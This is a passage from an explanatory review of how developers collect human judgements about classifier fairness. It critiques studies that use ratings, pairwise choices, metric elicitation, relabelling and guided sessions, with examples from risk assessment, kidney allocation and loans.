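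Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to evaluate the model, as a feedback study would. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and true positive rate and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against those of workers who had. The suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they would otherwise have missed, so the increase may not all be error. But a developer with only the second result could not tell that people working without them had given quite different answers. The suggestions also did not save any time, although workers who saw them had the extra task of rating how helpful they were.

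People may be harder to sway about a defendant. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had 531 crowd workers judge 40 offenders each. For each offender, the workers estimated the chance of a new arrest and predicted, yes or no, whether one had occurred. For 25 of the offenders, they also saw a risk tool's estimate. About half of the workers saw it immediately, and the rest answered first and could then revise their answers. The revised estimates were closer to the tool's than the estimates of workers who had seen it immediately. When revising, these workers moved their percentages towards the tool's but rarely changed a yes-or-no answer.

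This is reassuring for yes-or-no questions, but the tool displayed a percentage rather than a label. Fogliato and colleagues think this may be why their workers changed fewer yes-or-no answers than people did in an earlier experiment that displayed the tool's yes-or-no prediction. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) also cites two studies with contrary results, in which people followed an algorithm's recommendation more closely when they saw it before making a provisional judgement of their own.

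Asking for the rater's own label before showing the classifier's would keep the classifier's label from influencing it, but this gives up the agree/disagree format, since the developer then has the rater's own label. A compromise is to do this for a small random share of cases. If raters' own labels match the classifier's in 60 percent of those cases but raters agree with it in 73 percent of the others, seeing the classifier's label is probably influencing them.

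In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people's yes-or-no answers also didn't always match their probability estimates. On average, they put the chance of a new arrest at 50 percent, but they predicted one for 59 percent of the offenders, and they often said "yes" when they thought the chance was well below half. Two raters who both put a defendant's risk at 40 percent could therefore give opposite answers about the label "high risk". If the developer doesn't define "high" for raters, some of their disagreement will come from different readings of the word.

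### Raters who don't know

The model does not account for raters who have no opinion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was correct. Workers with no opinion had to choose "correct" or "incorrect" because the screen had no "don't know" option.

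People noticed 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 percent of those where the value came from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, only 31 percent got it right. One table had a correct value, but recognising it as correct required knowing about two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of people accepted it.

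If people who didn't know had guessed, about half would have been right. Instead, lack of knowledge led most of them to the same wrong answer in each case. They accepted a false value in one and rejected a true value in the other. A developer would naturally take 79 percent disagreement as strong evidence against the classifier.

Raters who viewed AI and automation favourably also missed more of the errors, and Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. A disagreement rate therefore depends partly on how many sceptics take part. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

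Adding "I can't tell" would at least separate these answers from real opinions. Suppose raters have no opinion on 5 of the 20 people labelled high in the example and click "agree" for all 5. The positive predictive value appears to be 12/20, or 60 percent, but among the cases on which raters have an opinion it is 7/15, or 47 percent. However, "I can't tell" also gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. A developer can still count these answers and see which cases receive them, which isn't possible when they are recorded as agreement.

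### Asking "too high or too low?"

When the labels have an order, as risk levels do, a developer can recover some of the missing information by asking raters who disagree whether the label is too high or too low. In the three-label example, only "medium" needs this question, because "low" can only be too low and "high" can only be too high. Suppose raters say the label is too high in 6 of the 9 disagreements on "medium" and too low in the other 3. They would then have labeled 6 people "low" and 3 "high".

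| True positive rate | Agree/disagree only | With direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70–100% | 74–87% |
| Medium | 54–100% | 54–100% |
| High | 39–100% | 48–80% |

One extra answer on 9 of the 100 people roughly halves the range for "high". It also brings the upper limit below 100 percent, so the developer can sometimes prove that two groups have different true positive rates. The range for "medium" doesn't change, because a rater who finds "low" too low may want either "medium" or "high". With only three labels, the developer might as well ask which of the other two the rater would choose, since that is just as quick and makes every rate exact.

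The direction of disagreement is also useful in itself. Raters might disagree with 30 percent of the "medium" labels given to women and 30 percent of those given to men, so that the positive predictive values are equal. If they think the disputed labels are too high for women and too low for men, they see the classifier as too harsh on women and too lenient on men. Agree/disagree answers alone would not show this.

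On the ten-point COMPAS scale, knowing whether a rater finds a score too high or too low helps less consistently. A rater who finds an 8 too low must want a 9 or 10, while one who finds it too high could want any of seven scores. If the developer only cares whether a score is above 4, the cutoff ProPublica used for "higher risk", showing raters just "low risk" or "higher risk" is better. The question then has only two possible labels, so the rates are exact. The developer has to group the scores into these two labels before asking, because a rater who disagrees with a 2 may want a 3, which is still "low risk".

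The follow-up question can also discourage disagreement if only those who disagree have to answer it. Beck and colleagues required a random half of their workers to correct any value they marked as incorrect. These workers marked fewer values as incorrect. They accepted more false values but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group rejects.

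Choosing a direction takes much less effort than finding a number in a table, so the effect would probably be smaller. A developer can avoid most of this effect by replacing the two questions with one that offers "too low", "about right", "too high" and "I can't tell". Every answer then takes one click, and the question is closer to the item-specific format that worked better in the European surveys. The rater still sees the classifier's label, so the developer would need the same check for anchoring.

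## Ratings and comparisons that reveal preferences

A developer can't tell which group fairness measure people care about from their agreement or disagreement with individual decisions. The developer could explain the measures and ask people which one they prefer, but in the second study by Saha and colleagues, people answered only about half of the questions about a single rule correctly. Several research groups instead ask for something simple, such as a rating or a choice between two classifiers, and calculate which measure best explains the answers. This avoids having to teach people the measures, but the result depends on assumptions about how people reach their answers.

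### The kidney survey

In December 2023, Telukunta and colleagues recruited 85 members of the public on Prolific to rate a classifier that estimates how likely each kidney offer is to be accepted. Eight people had technical problems and two failed attention checks, which left 75.

Each rater saw ten screens, one per donor. A screen showed the donor's age, race, gender and kidney quality, and listed ten possible recipients. For each recipient, it gave age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant, distance from the hospital, predicted probability of acceptance and the surgeon's actual decision. On each screen, the rater then scored the classifier's fairness from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair) four times: overall, between recipients under and over 50, between women and men, and between Black recipients and everyone else. Each screen therefore had 74 values to read and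 four questions to answer, or 740 values and 40 answers in all.

The screens are hard to read, even though the answers are easy to give. To check whether the classifier is equally accurate for women and men, a rater would have to turn ten percentages into predictions, compare them with ten decisions, sort the results by gender and work out the share of matches for each. Telukunta and colleagues had already shortened the list to ten possible recipients, from as many as thousands, to avoid overwhelming people.

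### From ratings to weights

The model assumes that raters care about six group fairness measures to different degrees. Each measure has a weight β between 0 and 1, and the six weights add up to 1. For each screen, the researchers calculate the gap φ between the two groups on each measure. The rater's overall impression is then

ψ = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₆φ₆.

A ψ of 0 means completely fair, and 1 or −1 means completely unfair. The model divides the distance from 0 to 1 into seven equal bands, which correspond to ratings from 7 down to 1. Suppose the gap is 0.4 in selection rates and 0.1 in accuracy. A rater who cares only about selection rates has a ψ of 0.4, which corresponds to a rating of 5. A rater who gives three-quarters of the weight to accuracy and one-quarter to selection rates has a ψ of 0.175, which corresponds to a rating of 6.

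Real raters are less exact, so the model adds noise to ψ. It gives every rating some probability, which is higher when the noisy ψ is more likely to fall in that rating's band. The researchers then use gradient descent to look for the single set of weights that best fits all 75 people. This method repeatedly predicts the ratings and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

| Rate compared between groups | Weight for age | Weight for gender | Weight for race |
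|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| False positive rate | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Selection rate | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Positive predictive value | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| True positive rate | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that equal accuracy matters most to the public and that people see the classifier as reasonably fair.

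### Problems with the weights

Two of the six measures contain the same information, because the misclassification rate is 1 minus the true positive rate. If the gap in one is 0.3, the gap in the other is −0.3. The model's predicted rating depends on the size of ψ but not its sign, so it is the same for someone who cares only about true positive rates as for someone who cares only about misclassification rates. Their ratings therefore can't be used to distinguish them. If raters also care about other measures, the model can separate the two measures only by whether the gap adds to the other gaps or offsets them. Someone who splits all their weight equally between the two measures has a ψ of 0 on every screen, so the model predicts that they will rate every classifier as perfectly fair, even though they care only about missed acceptances.

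Other gaps can cancel out in the same way. If one measure favours men by 0.4 and another favours women by 0.4, the model predicts a 7 when the weights are equal, even though a rater who dislikes both gaps has two reasons to object.

The screens also contained very little information about true positive rates. A donor has at most two kidneys to give, so at most two of the ten recipients can have received one. In the paper's example screen, only a 43-year-old multiracial woman received a kidney, so the true positive rate is undefined for men, Black recipients and people over 50. The paper doesn't explain how it handled such cases. The near-zero weights for this measure are therefore weak evidence that people don't care about it.

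The method can also mistake leniency for a preference. If people give high ratings because they notice nothing wrong, the model can fit those ratings only by putting weight on measures with small gaps. Accuracy and false positive rates had small gaps and received most of the weight, while true positive rates had gaps of around 0.5 for age and gender and received almost none. Leniency can't fully explain these weights, since positive predictive values also had almost no gap but received little weight. Testing a second classifier with a large accuracy gap would help distinguish leniency from preference, because people who care about accuracy should rate it lower and lenient people should not.

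Finally, the fit depended on the starting weights. In simulations, the algorithm converged well from random weights but not from six equal ones. The simulated raters had known weights, so the researchers could have checked whether the algorithm recovered them. But they report only how closely the fitted weights reproduced the ratings, and different weights can produce the same ratings.

### Choosing the more discriminatory classifier

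Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked participants for choices instead of ratings. Each question showed ten fictional people with their race, gender and true outcome, and the predictions of two classifiers that were equally accurate overall. Participants chose the more discriminatory classifier and typed a reason. One hundred crowd workers answered questions about predicting crime, and another hundred answered questions about predicting skin cancer. Each worker earned $5.

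The researchers wanted to know which of four measures best matched each person's choices: equal selection rates, equal accuracy, equal positive predictive values or equal true positive rates. Most of the 9,262 possible questions would reveal little about any one person, so their program chose each question based on that person's earlier answers. It started by giving the four measures equal probability. After every answer, it updated the probabilities and picked the question that should best distinguish between the remaining measures.

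For example, suppose someone who cares about selection rates has an 80 percent chance of choosing classifier A, and someone who cares about any of the other measures has a 30 percent chance. If the person chooses A, the probability that they care about selection rates rises from 25 to 47 percent. Two more answers like this raise it to 86 percent. In the researchers' simulations, about 20 adaptive questions identified a person's measure, compared with at least 600 random ones.

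The program matched 80 of the 100 people in the crime scenario and 73 of the 100 in the cancer scenario to equal selection rates, each with a probability above 80 percent. It could not confidently match 14 people in the crime scenario and 24 in the cancer scenario to any measure. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that equal selection rates, the simplest measure, best capture how people see fairness.

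But selection rates are also the easiest of the four measures to see, because people can count predictions without checking them against the outcomes. To test whether ease explained the result, the researchers gave 20 people in each scenario a menu that already showed the gaps on all four measures. In the crime scenario, 17 of the 20 still matched equal selection rates, but in the cancer scenario only 9 did. The paper describes both results as majorities, though 9 out of 20 is less than half. Twenty people are too few to settle the question, but ease may well explain part of the cancer result.

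Srivastava and colleagues also argue that the right measure for a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is fair. The objection seems right, but a developer may still want to know what people will object to.

### Who should be treated alike

People may care about something that no standard fairness measure captures, so Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked about pairs of people instead of classifiers. They gave 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should be treated equally. The students saw eight attributes of each defendant but not whether the defendant had been arrested again.

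Each "yes" becomes a constraint that a new classifier must give both defendants nearly the same probability of a positive label. The researchers then train the most accurate classifier that satisfies one student's constraints. Loosening the constraints lets the classifier make fewer errors, so the researchers can plot how much accuracy it loses by meeting each student's idea of fairness.

Without constraints, the classifier was wrong for 32 percent of defendants. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, while others could be fully met only by a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss. Students who imposed more constraints tended to get less accurate classifiers (a correlation of 0.69), but even among students with about 16 constraints, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points.

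Together, the students imposed 1,432 constraints, or about 33 each. The classifier could reach its best accuracy while violating the average constraint by about 25 percent. Jung and colleagues take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. That's possible, but small violations of many constraints would give the same average.

This method gives people more freedom than a choice among four measures. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar case, arguing that it is much easier to say who is equally deserving than to state how similar two people are. But a student who asks for two people to be treated alike doesn't specify how to treat them, so a classifier could satisfy the request by labeling both "high risk" or both "low risk". The answers also don't produce a fairness measure that a developer could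 report for an existing classifier.

### Finding a trade-off by binary search

Metric elicitation is a more mathematical way to learn from comparisons. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a person has a fixed trade-off between kinds of error, even if they can't state it. The person repeatedly says which of two classifiers they prefer, and the method uses the answers to narrow down the trade-off.

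Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer risks spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and a classifier flags everyone above some cutoff. A cutoff of 50 percent misses 125 cancers and causes 125 false alarms. A cutoff of 25 percent misses 31 cancers and causes 281 false alarms. For a patient who feels that a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 20 percent, because a 20 percent chance of a missed cancer is then as bad as an 80 percent chance of a false alarm.

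The search starts without this information, so its initial range includes every cutoff from 0 to 100 percent. The patient first compares the cutoffs a quarter and half of the way through the range. If the patient prefers the lower one, the best cutoff must be in the lower half, so the search keeps that half. Otherwise, the patient compares the middle cutoff with the one three-quarters of the way through. The search keeps the middle half of the range if the patient prefers the middle cutoff, and the upper half if not. It repeats these steps until the range is narrower than 5 points.

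| Range of cutoffs | Choices (preferred cutoff first) | New range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 25 over 50 | 0–50% |
| 0–50% | 25 over 12.5; 25 over 37.5 | 12.5–37.5% |
| 12.5–37.5% | 18.8 over 25 | 12.5–25% |
| 12.5–25% | 18.8 over 15.6; 18.8 over 21.9 | 15.6–21.9% |
| 15.6–21.9% | 18.8 over 17.2; 20.3 over 18.8 | 18.8–21.9% |

After eight choices, the midpoint is 20.3 percent, so the patient considers a missed cancer about 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Halving the range again would take at most two more choices. The original algorithm uses four questions per round, and *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) notes that three are enough in practice. Two are enough here because the answers are perfectly consistent.

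Later answers can't always correct an inconsistent one. If the patient misreads the first question and picks 50 percent over 25, the search never tests values below 25 percent. Even if every later answer is right, it ends at 26.6 percent, or a ratio of 2.8, with no sign of the error. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their method tolerates errors, but they assume that people make them only when they consider the two classifiers almost equally good. That assumption is reasonable for the last round, where the patient chooses between 15 missed cancers with 343 false alarms and 18 missed cancers with 330, but it doesn't cover a bored or confused rater who gets an easy question wrong.

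*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* describes a trial of the method with ten university graduates in their twenties. Their choices implied that correctly detecting a cancer mattered between 1.8 and 31 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient. Each person then made 15 more choices between random pairs of classifiers. The fitted trade-offs predicted 91 percent of these choices on average, ranging from 73 to 100 percent per person. The trial did not test a simpler method for comparison, and a rule such as "always prefer fewer missed cancers" might also have done well. None of the participants could say with full confidence how much worse one error was than the other, which supports asking for comparisons.

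*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends these searches from overall errors to gaps between groups. The method then has to find a weight for each kind of error, a weight for each kind of gap between each pair of groups, and the importance of the gaps relative to the errors. This requires more questions, and raters have to compare results for several groups at once.

### Jobs, bail and loans

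In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 crowd workers to choose the better of two job-matching classifiers in each of 20 questions. Each question showed ten applicants' race, expertise and whether an employer had hired them, along with both classifiers' predictions. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to four measures of performance and three of fairness, then grouped people with similar weights into five clusters. The two largest clusters, which together contained 89 percent of participants, showed no clear preference on any fairness measure. One favoured a high positive predictive value and the other a high true negative rate, although the paper is inconsistent about which cluster favoured which measure.

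The design could have produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that most people care about performance rather than fairness. The model treats each group fairness measure as a ratio, such as the selection rate of Black applicants divided by that of white applicants, and assumes that each person always wants it higher or always wants it lower. Someone who wants equal rates will prefer a higher ratio when it is below 1 and a lower one when it is above 1. The model may then assign the ratio a weight near zero for this person and record no clear preference for fairness.

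Twenty choices are also few for estimating seven weights, and many of them reveal little. The two classifiers in each question disagreed about only two applicants, and only one classifier was right about each applicant. So in about half of the questions, one classifier made no mistakes and the other made two. Choosing the one with no mistakes doesn't show which kind of accuracy a person cares about. Also, 94.8 percent of participants said they had built a machine-learning model, so either they were not typical non-experts or some of them did not answer carefully.

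In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues had 502 crowd workers each compare two classifiers for granting bail. In later papers describing the study, Yokota and Nakao report that people saw a classifier as biased when its false positive rates put Black defendants at a disadvantage, while Telukunta and colleagues report a preference for equal true positive rates. These may be the same finding. A harmless defendant whom the classifier labels dangerous is a false positive if "positive" means "high risk", but lowers the true positive rate if "positive" means "safe to release".

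In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran two online experiments on loans to compare three definitions of fairness. Srivastava and colleagues summarise these as treating similar people similarly, never favouring a worse applicant over a better one, and giving each applicant a chance of approval in proportion to their chance of being the best choice. People tended to prefer the last, called calibrated fairness. The results also gave some support to affirmative action.

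### Why the results differ

| Study | Decision | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telukunta and colleagues | Kidney offers | How fair is this classifier? | Equal accuracy |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Crime, skin cancer | Which is more discriminatory? | Equal selection rates |
| Yokota and Nakao | Job matching | Which is better? | Performance, with no clear fairness preference |
| Harrison and colleagues | Bail | Comparison of two classifiers | Equal false positive rates, by one account |
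| Saxena and colleagues | Loans | Which definition is fairest? | Calibrated fairness |

These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies offered people different options. Saxena and colleagues asked how to treat individual applicants, so participants could not favour equal accuracy between groups. Srivastava and colleagues kept overall accuracy the same within each pair, so their main experiment could not show whether people would give up some equality for better predictions.

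In a separate survey, people compared three classifiers. One was 89 percent accurate for women and 99 percent for men, another was 86 percent accurate for both, and the third was in between. People put more weight on accuracy when the stakes were high, such as in diagnosing skin cancer, than when they were low, such as in predicting how severe someone's flu would be. The equal classifier was less accurate than the first for both women and men, so people who rejected it may have wanted better predictions for women and were not necessarily indifferent to equality.

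The wording probably matters too, since "discriminatory" directs attention to groups and "better" suggests making fewer mistakes. The information people see also affects which measures they can use. In the kidney survey, they saw probabilities, such as 49 or 59 percent, but the analysis converted these into "reject" and "accept", so a rater may see little difference between two recipients who end up in opposite categories.

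People may also want different things from different classifiers. Equal false positive rates seem especially important for bail, where a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. No study asked the same question about all six decisions, so the results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the setting and how much from the method. A developer shouldn't apply the measure preferred in one of these studies to another classifier.

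### Ratings, choices and rankings

Simple answers don't always make for a simple task. Counting the values on each screen shows that the choices involved as much reading as the ratings, or more:

| Study | Values per screen | Screens | Values in total | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telukunta and colleagues | 74 | 10 | 740 | 40 ratings |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 50 | up to 20 | up to 1,000 | up to 20 choices, with reasons |
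| Yokota and Nakao | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 20 choices |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 | 50 | 800 | 50 yes-or-no answers |

The totals overstate the effort in some cases. Srivastava and colleagues used colours and kept the ten people's race and gender the same throughout, and Yokota and Nakao made only two rows differ. But comparing two classifiers adds to cognitive load because the rater has to keep both in mind. Choosing between two summaries, as in metric elicitation, requires much less reading, though people first need to understand them.

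A rating can carry more information than a choice. A seven-point scale can distinguish up to seven opinions, while a choice between two classifiers distinguishes two. Ratings can also show that a person finds both classifiers unfair, or both fine, which a forced choice hides. But people use the scale differently. One person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3, and the same person may become stricter after seeing a very unfair classifier. Choices avoid this problem because people only decide which classifier is better or worse. Hiranandani and colleagues prefer choices because people are often inaccurate when they judge something on its own.

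Ranking several classifiers yields more information per question than asking raters to choose between two. A ranking of four replaces six pairwise choices, but the rater has to weigh four sets of results at once. Ranking also hides inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will reveal this in pairwise choices, but a ranking forces them to put the three in order.

None of these studies compared the three formats directly. Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, cite research in which the choice between rankings and ratings affected the accuracy of group decisions. In their own experiment, people judged whether a picture contained a certain object and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Adding the average confidence to the analysis made the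 final labels more accurate. Fairness has no right answer to check against, but confidence ratings could help a developer distinguish a strong preference from a weak one.

For most non-experts, a choice between two short summaries is probably the best starting point, with options to say that the two are equally fair or that neither is acceptable. Ratings are more useful when the developer needs to know whether a classifier is acceptable at all, since the preferred classifier in a pair may still be bad.

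### Menus and unstable answers

All of these methods except the one by Jung and colleagues assume that people's preferences can be expressed using the measures on the researchers' list. If the list omits the measure someone cares about, the method may assign them a different one that happens to favour similar choices.

Srivastava and colleagues provide a rare test of this. They repeated their experiment with 50 people in each scenario, after removing equal selection rates from the list and adding two other measures. The program could not confidently match 50 percent of people to a measure in the crime scenario and 52 percent in the cancer scenario. The researchers say this supports their original finding, and it does suggest that the missing measure mattered. But the program still confidently matched the rest to other measures. In the crime scenario, it matched 32 percent to equal false positive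 rates and 18 percent to equal true positive rates. If these people were like the first group, 80 percent of them chose by selection rates, so at least 30 percent were confidently matched to a measure that was not their first choice. This estimate is rough because the second experiment also used the menu of calculated gaps, but it shows that a high probability does not guarantee that the right measure was on the list.

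People may also have no stable preference. One participant whom the program could not match to a measure gave reasons based on false negatives in some questions and on accuracy in others. This person may have been confused, or may have cared about different measures in different cases. A method designed to find one measure per person can't show which.

The most direct test of whether a person's answers are stable would be to ask the same question twice, but none of the kidney survey, Srivastava and colleagues, Yokota and Nakao, or the ten-person trial reports doing so. The closest evidence is the trial's 91 percent accuracy in predicting later choices, but a few graduates made those choices only minutes later, on different questions. In choice experiments, Bansak and colleagues found stable effects over 30 choices, but these were averages, which can stay the same while individuals change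 their minds.

Repeating a few questions would add little work. If a rater's answers reflect their actual preference nine times out of ten, they will answer a repeated question the same way 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Such a rater would get all eight choices in the cancer example right only 43 percent of the time. A method that updates probabilities can recover from an early mistake if later answers contradict it, so it suits such raters better than a binary search does. If repeated answers match only about half the time, the rater is in effect guessing, and no method can recover a preference from the answers.

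To test how the list of measures affects the results, a developer can hold back some of each person's choices and check whether the fitted measure predicts them better than a simple rule, such as preferring the classifier with fewer errors. The developer can also remove one measure from the list and refit the same choices. If many people are then matched just as confidently to another measure, the questions did not distinguish the two measures well enough, and the developer needs new pairs of classifiers that those measures rank differently.

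## Corrections and guided sessions

A developer can ask people for more detailed feedback, and help them give it, instead of inferring what they want from simple answers. Raters can correct the classifier's decisions directly, or a researcher can spend an hour or two explaining fairness measures to them and asking which they would use. These methods collect rules and reasons that a "yes" or "no" can't convey, but they take much more time, and the extra information does not always make a classifier fairer.

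### Relabelling and reweighting

Suppose a bank's classifier gives loan applicants 3 points for having savings and 2 points for each year in their current job, subtracts 4 points if they are foreign workers, and grants a loan to anyone with at least 5 points. A foreign worker with savings and two years in the job scores 3 points and is refused. A rater who objects can relabel the decision as "grant". The developer then adds the corrected case to the training data and retrains the classifier. Alternatively, the rater can change an attribute's weight. Removing the 4-point penalty raises this applicant's score to 7, which is enough for a loan, and also raises the score of every other foreign worker.

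When there are only two labels, a developer learns no more from a rater's relabelling than from the rater's disagreement. The developer learns more when the rater changes a weight, because the change identifies what the rater objects to. But it also changes decisions the rater has never seen, possibly in ways the rater would dislike.

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, adapted this approach from explanatory debugging, in which a program shows how it reached an answer, the user corrects it, and the program shows the effect. Two principles of explanatory debugging are that explanations should be complete and that they should not overwhelm people, which are hard to reconcile when a classifier uses many attributes. After workshops with 12 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, the researchers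 built a prototype for loan decisions and tested it online with 388 people. Nakao and Stumpf also worked on a follow-up, *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), in which Taka, Nakao and colleagues wrote that the corrections could increase fairness, but that the first study had used only one fairness measure and one attribute, which was not legally protected.

The follow-up was a harder test because the classifier used 49 attributes of loan applicants. In the first of two experiments, 58 people marked decisions as fair or unfair and could adjust the weights, but did not see the effects of their corrections. In the second, the researchers retrained the classifier after each correction and showed the 66 participants its new accuracy and two fairness measures. When someone marked a refusal as unfair, the researchers added it to the training data as an acceptance. This assumes the rater wanted the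 opposite decision, but someone might agree with a refusal and object to the reason for it.

The weights also worked less directly than in the points example. The researchers used XGBoost, software that combines many decision trees. The weights affect how often XGBoost considers an attribute when it samples attributes for a tree. Tripling the weight of income therefore doesn't guarantee that income will count three times as much, or even that it will count more than before.

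### Fairness and accuracy after the corrections

Taka and colleagues pooled everyone's corrections and retrained the classifier. For each attribute, the table shows the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

| | First experiment: before | Unfair marks | Marks and weights | Second experiment: before | Unfair marks | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
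| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Accuracy fell slightly. In the second experiment, the classifier made 7 more wrong predictions on 1,000 test applications with the marks alone and 19 more with the weights. The gains in the first experiment were also small, though they appeared for all three attributes. Differences in true positive rates shrank a little more, for example from 0.23 to 0.19 for marital status.

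In the second experiment, acceptance rates became less equal between age groups and between women and men, even though people could see measures of this. Taka and colleagues say that the ratio for gender stayed above 0.8, a common legal benchmark in the United States, but it fell to 0.78 with the weights. This may be because each person saw only the effect of their own corrections, and the pooled corrections may have had a different effect. Each person's own version of the classifier did somewhat better on age by one measure, the average gap in true and false positive rates, but still did worse on acceptance rates.

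People may also have had a different goal. In the first experiment, 39 of them changed the weight of car ownership, mostly lowering it, while only 28 changed the weight of gender. Those who changed the weight of income roughly quadrupled it on average. Someone who thinks a loan should depend on income may accept that young applicants get fewer loans. Taka and colleagues discuss ignoring people whose feedback makes a classifier less fair, but they acknowledge that what counts as "bad" feedback depends on the chosen measure. A developer who discarded such feedback would keep only the feedback of people who share the developer's view of fairness.

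The task was demanding. Participants in both experiments had 20 minutes. In the second, they complained of too much information and too little time in 17 responses and described the screen as complex or confusing in another 21, although they praised it as easy in 11. On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, mental demand averaged 17.2, apparently out of 21. More than half of the participants said they judged fairness partly by looking through applications and following their intuition. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour.

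### Inside a guided session

In a guided session, a researcher sits with one person and takes them through the decisions that an auditor would normally make. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It uses a familiar scenario in which a classifier uses 20 attributes to predict whether a loan applicant has good or bad credit.

| Stage | Average time | What the person does |
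|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 15 minutes | Reads about the study and answers background questions |
| Attributes | 20 minutes | Chooses the attributes that matter for fairness and ranks them |
| Measures | 55 minutes | Chooses a fairness measure for each attribute and sets a limit on unfairness |
| Review | 10 minutes | Changes the ranking if they wish |

The session took about 110 minutes, including a closing questionnaire. Before each task, the researcher explained it and played a two- to three-minute video. The researcher answered questions about the procedure and asked people to explain their choices, but gave no opinions on fairness.

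For each fairness measure, the screen showed a definition in plain language, a bar chart, the calculation, and a picture of the individual applicants sorted into coloured groups. Suppose 50 men and 25 women have good credit, and the classifier recognises 45 of the men and 20 of the women. The person can see the 45 and the 20 as blocks of applicants, see how they were converted to 90 and 80 percent, and compare the 10-point difference with their own limit. If their limit is 5 points, the classifier is unfair by their standard. Such comparisons are hard because they require combining information, and the display does much of this for the person, who can return to any part of it.

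The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26. On average, these 26 chose about six attributes, including some that anti-discrimination law does not cover, such as whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty of them used different measures for different attributes. The most frequently chosen measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction stay the same when only the attribute changes.

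Nobody in this study chose equal selection rates, although that measure matched about three-quarters of people's choices in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the two studies used different decisions, lists of measures and methods. But some participants in this study chose a related measure that compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. Srivastava and colleagues did not offer that option. People who seem to want equal selection rates may want them only among comparable applicants.

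The other four people thought that a fair classifier should only judge who can afford a loan. They were choosing which attributes the classifier should use, whereas the session was about which groups to protect from unequal results. Leaving them out made the analysis cleaner, but it also removed people whose idea of fairness the two-hour session wasn't designed to record.

### Parents and social workers

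In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues applied a similar method to a more difficult subject. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk tool to help child abuse hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers interviewed 12 parents and social workers about this kind of tool as the participants explored its predictions on a screen.

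The interviewer began with pairs of families that differed in one respect and asked whether the tool should treat them equally. Later pairs differed in several respects. People answered without seeing any predictions, so the tool could not influence these first answers. The interviewer also asked whether the tool should ignore an attribute such as race, label equal shares of each group as high-risk, or make errors equally often in each group. After answering these questions, people saw predictions and looked for unfair ones.

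People could also specify what makes two families similar. The screen ordered families by their distance from a chosen one,

distance = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …),

where each d is the difference in one attribute and each w is a weight that the person sets. Someone who sets the weight of race to zero is saying that two families who differ only in race are the same for this purpose. This gives the developer a definition of similarity, which is the missing ingredient in any rule that similar people should get similar decisions.

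Participants slightly preferred equal error rates to the other two rules, but a sample of 12 is too small to show what parents or social workers in general prefer. The participants agreed little about which pairs of families deserved equal treatment. This is a problem for a developer who wants a single answer, though the interviews did record people's reasons.

### Negotiating in teams

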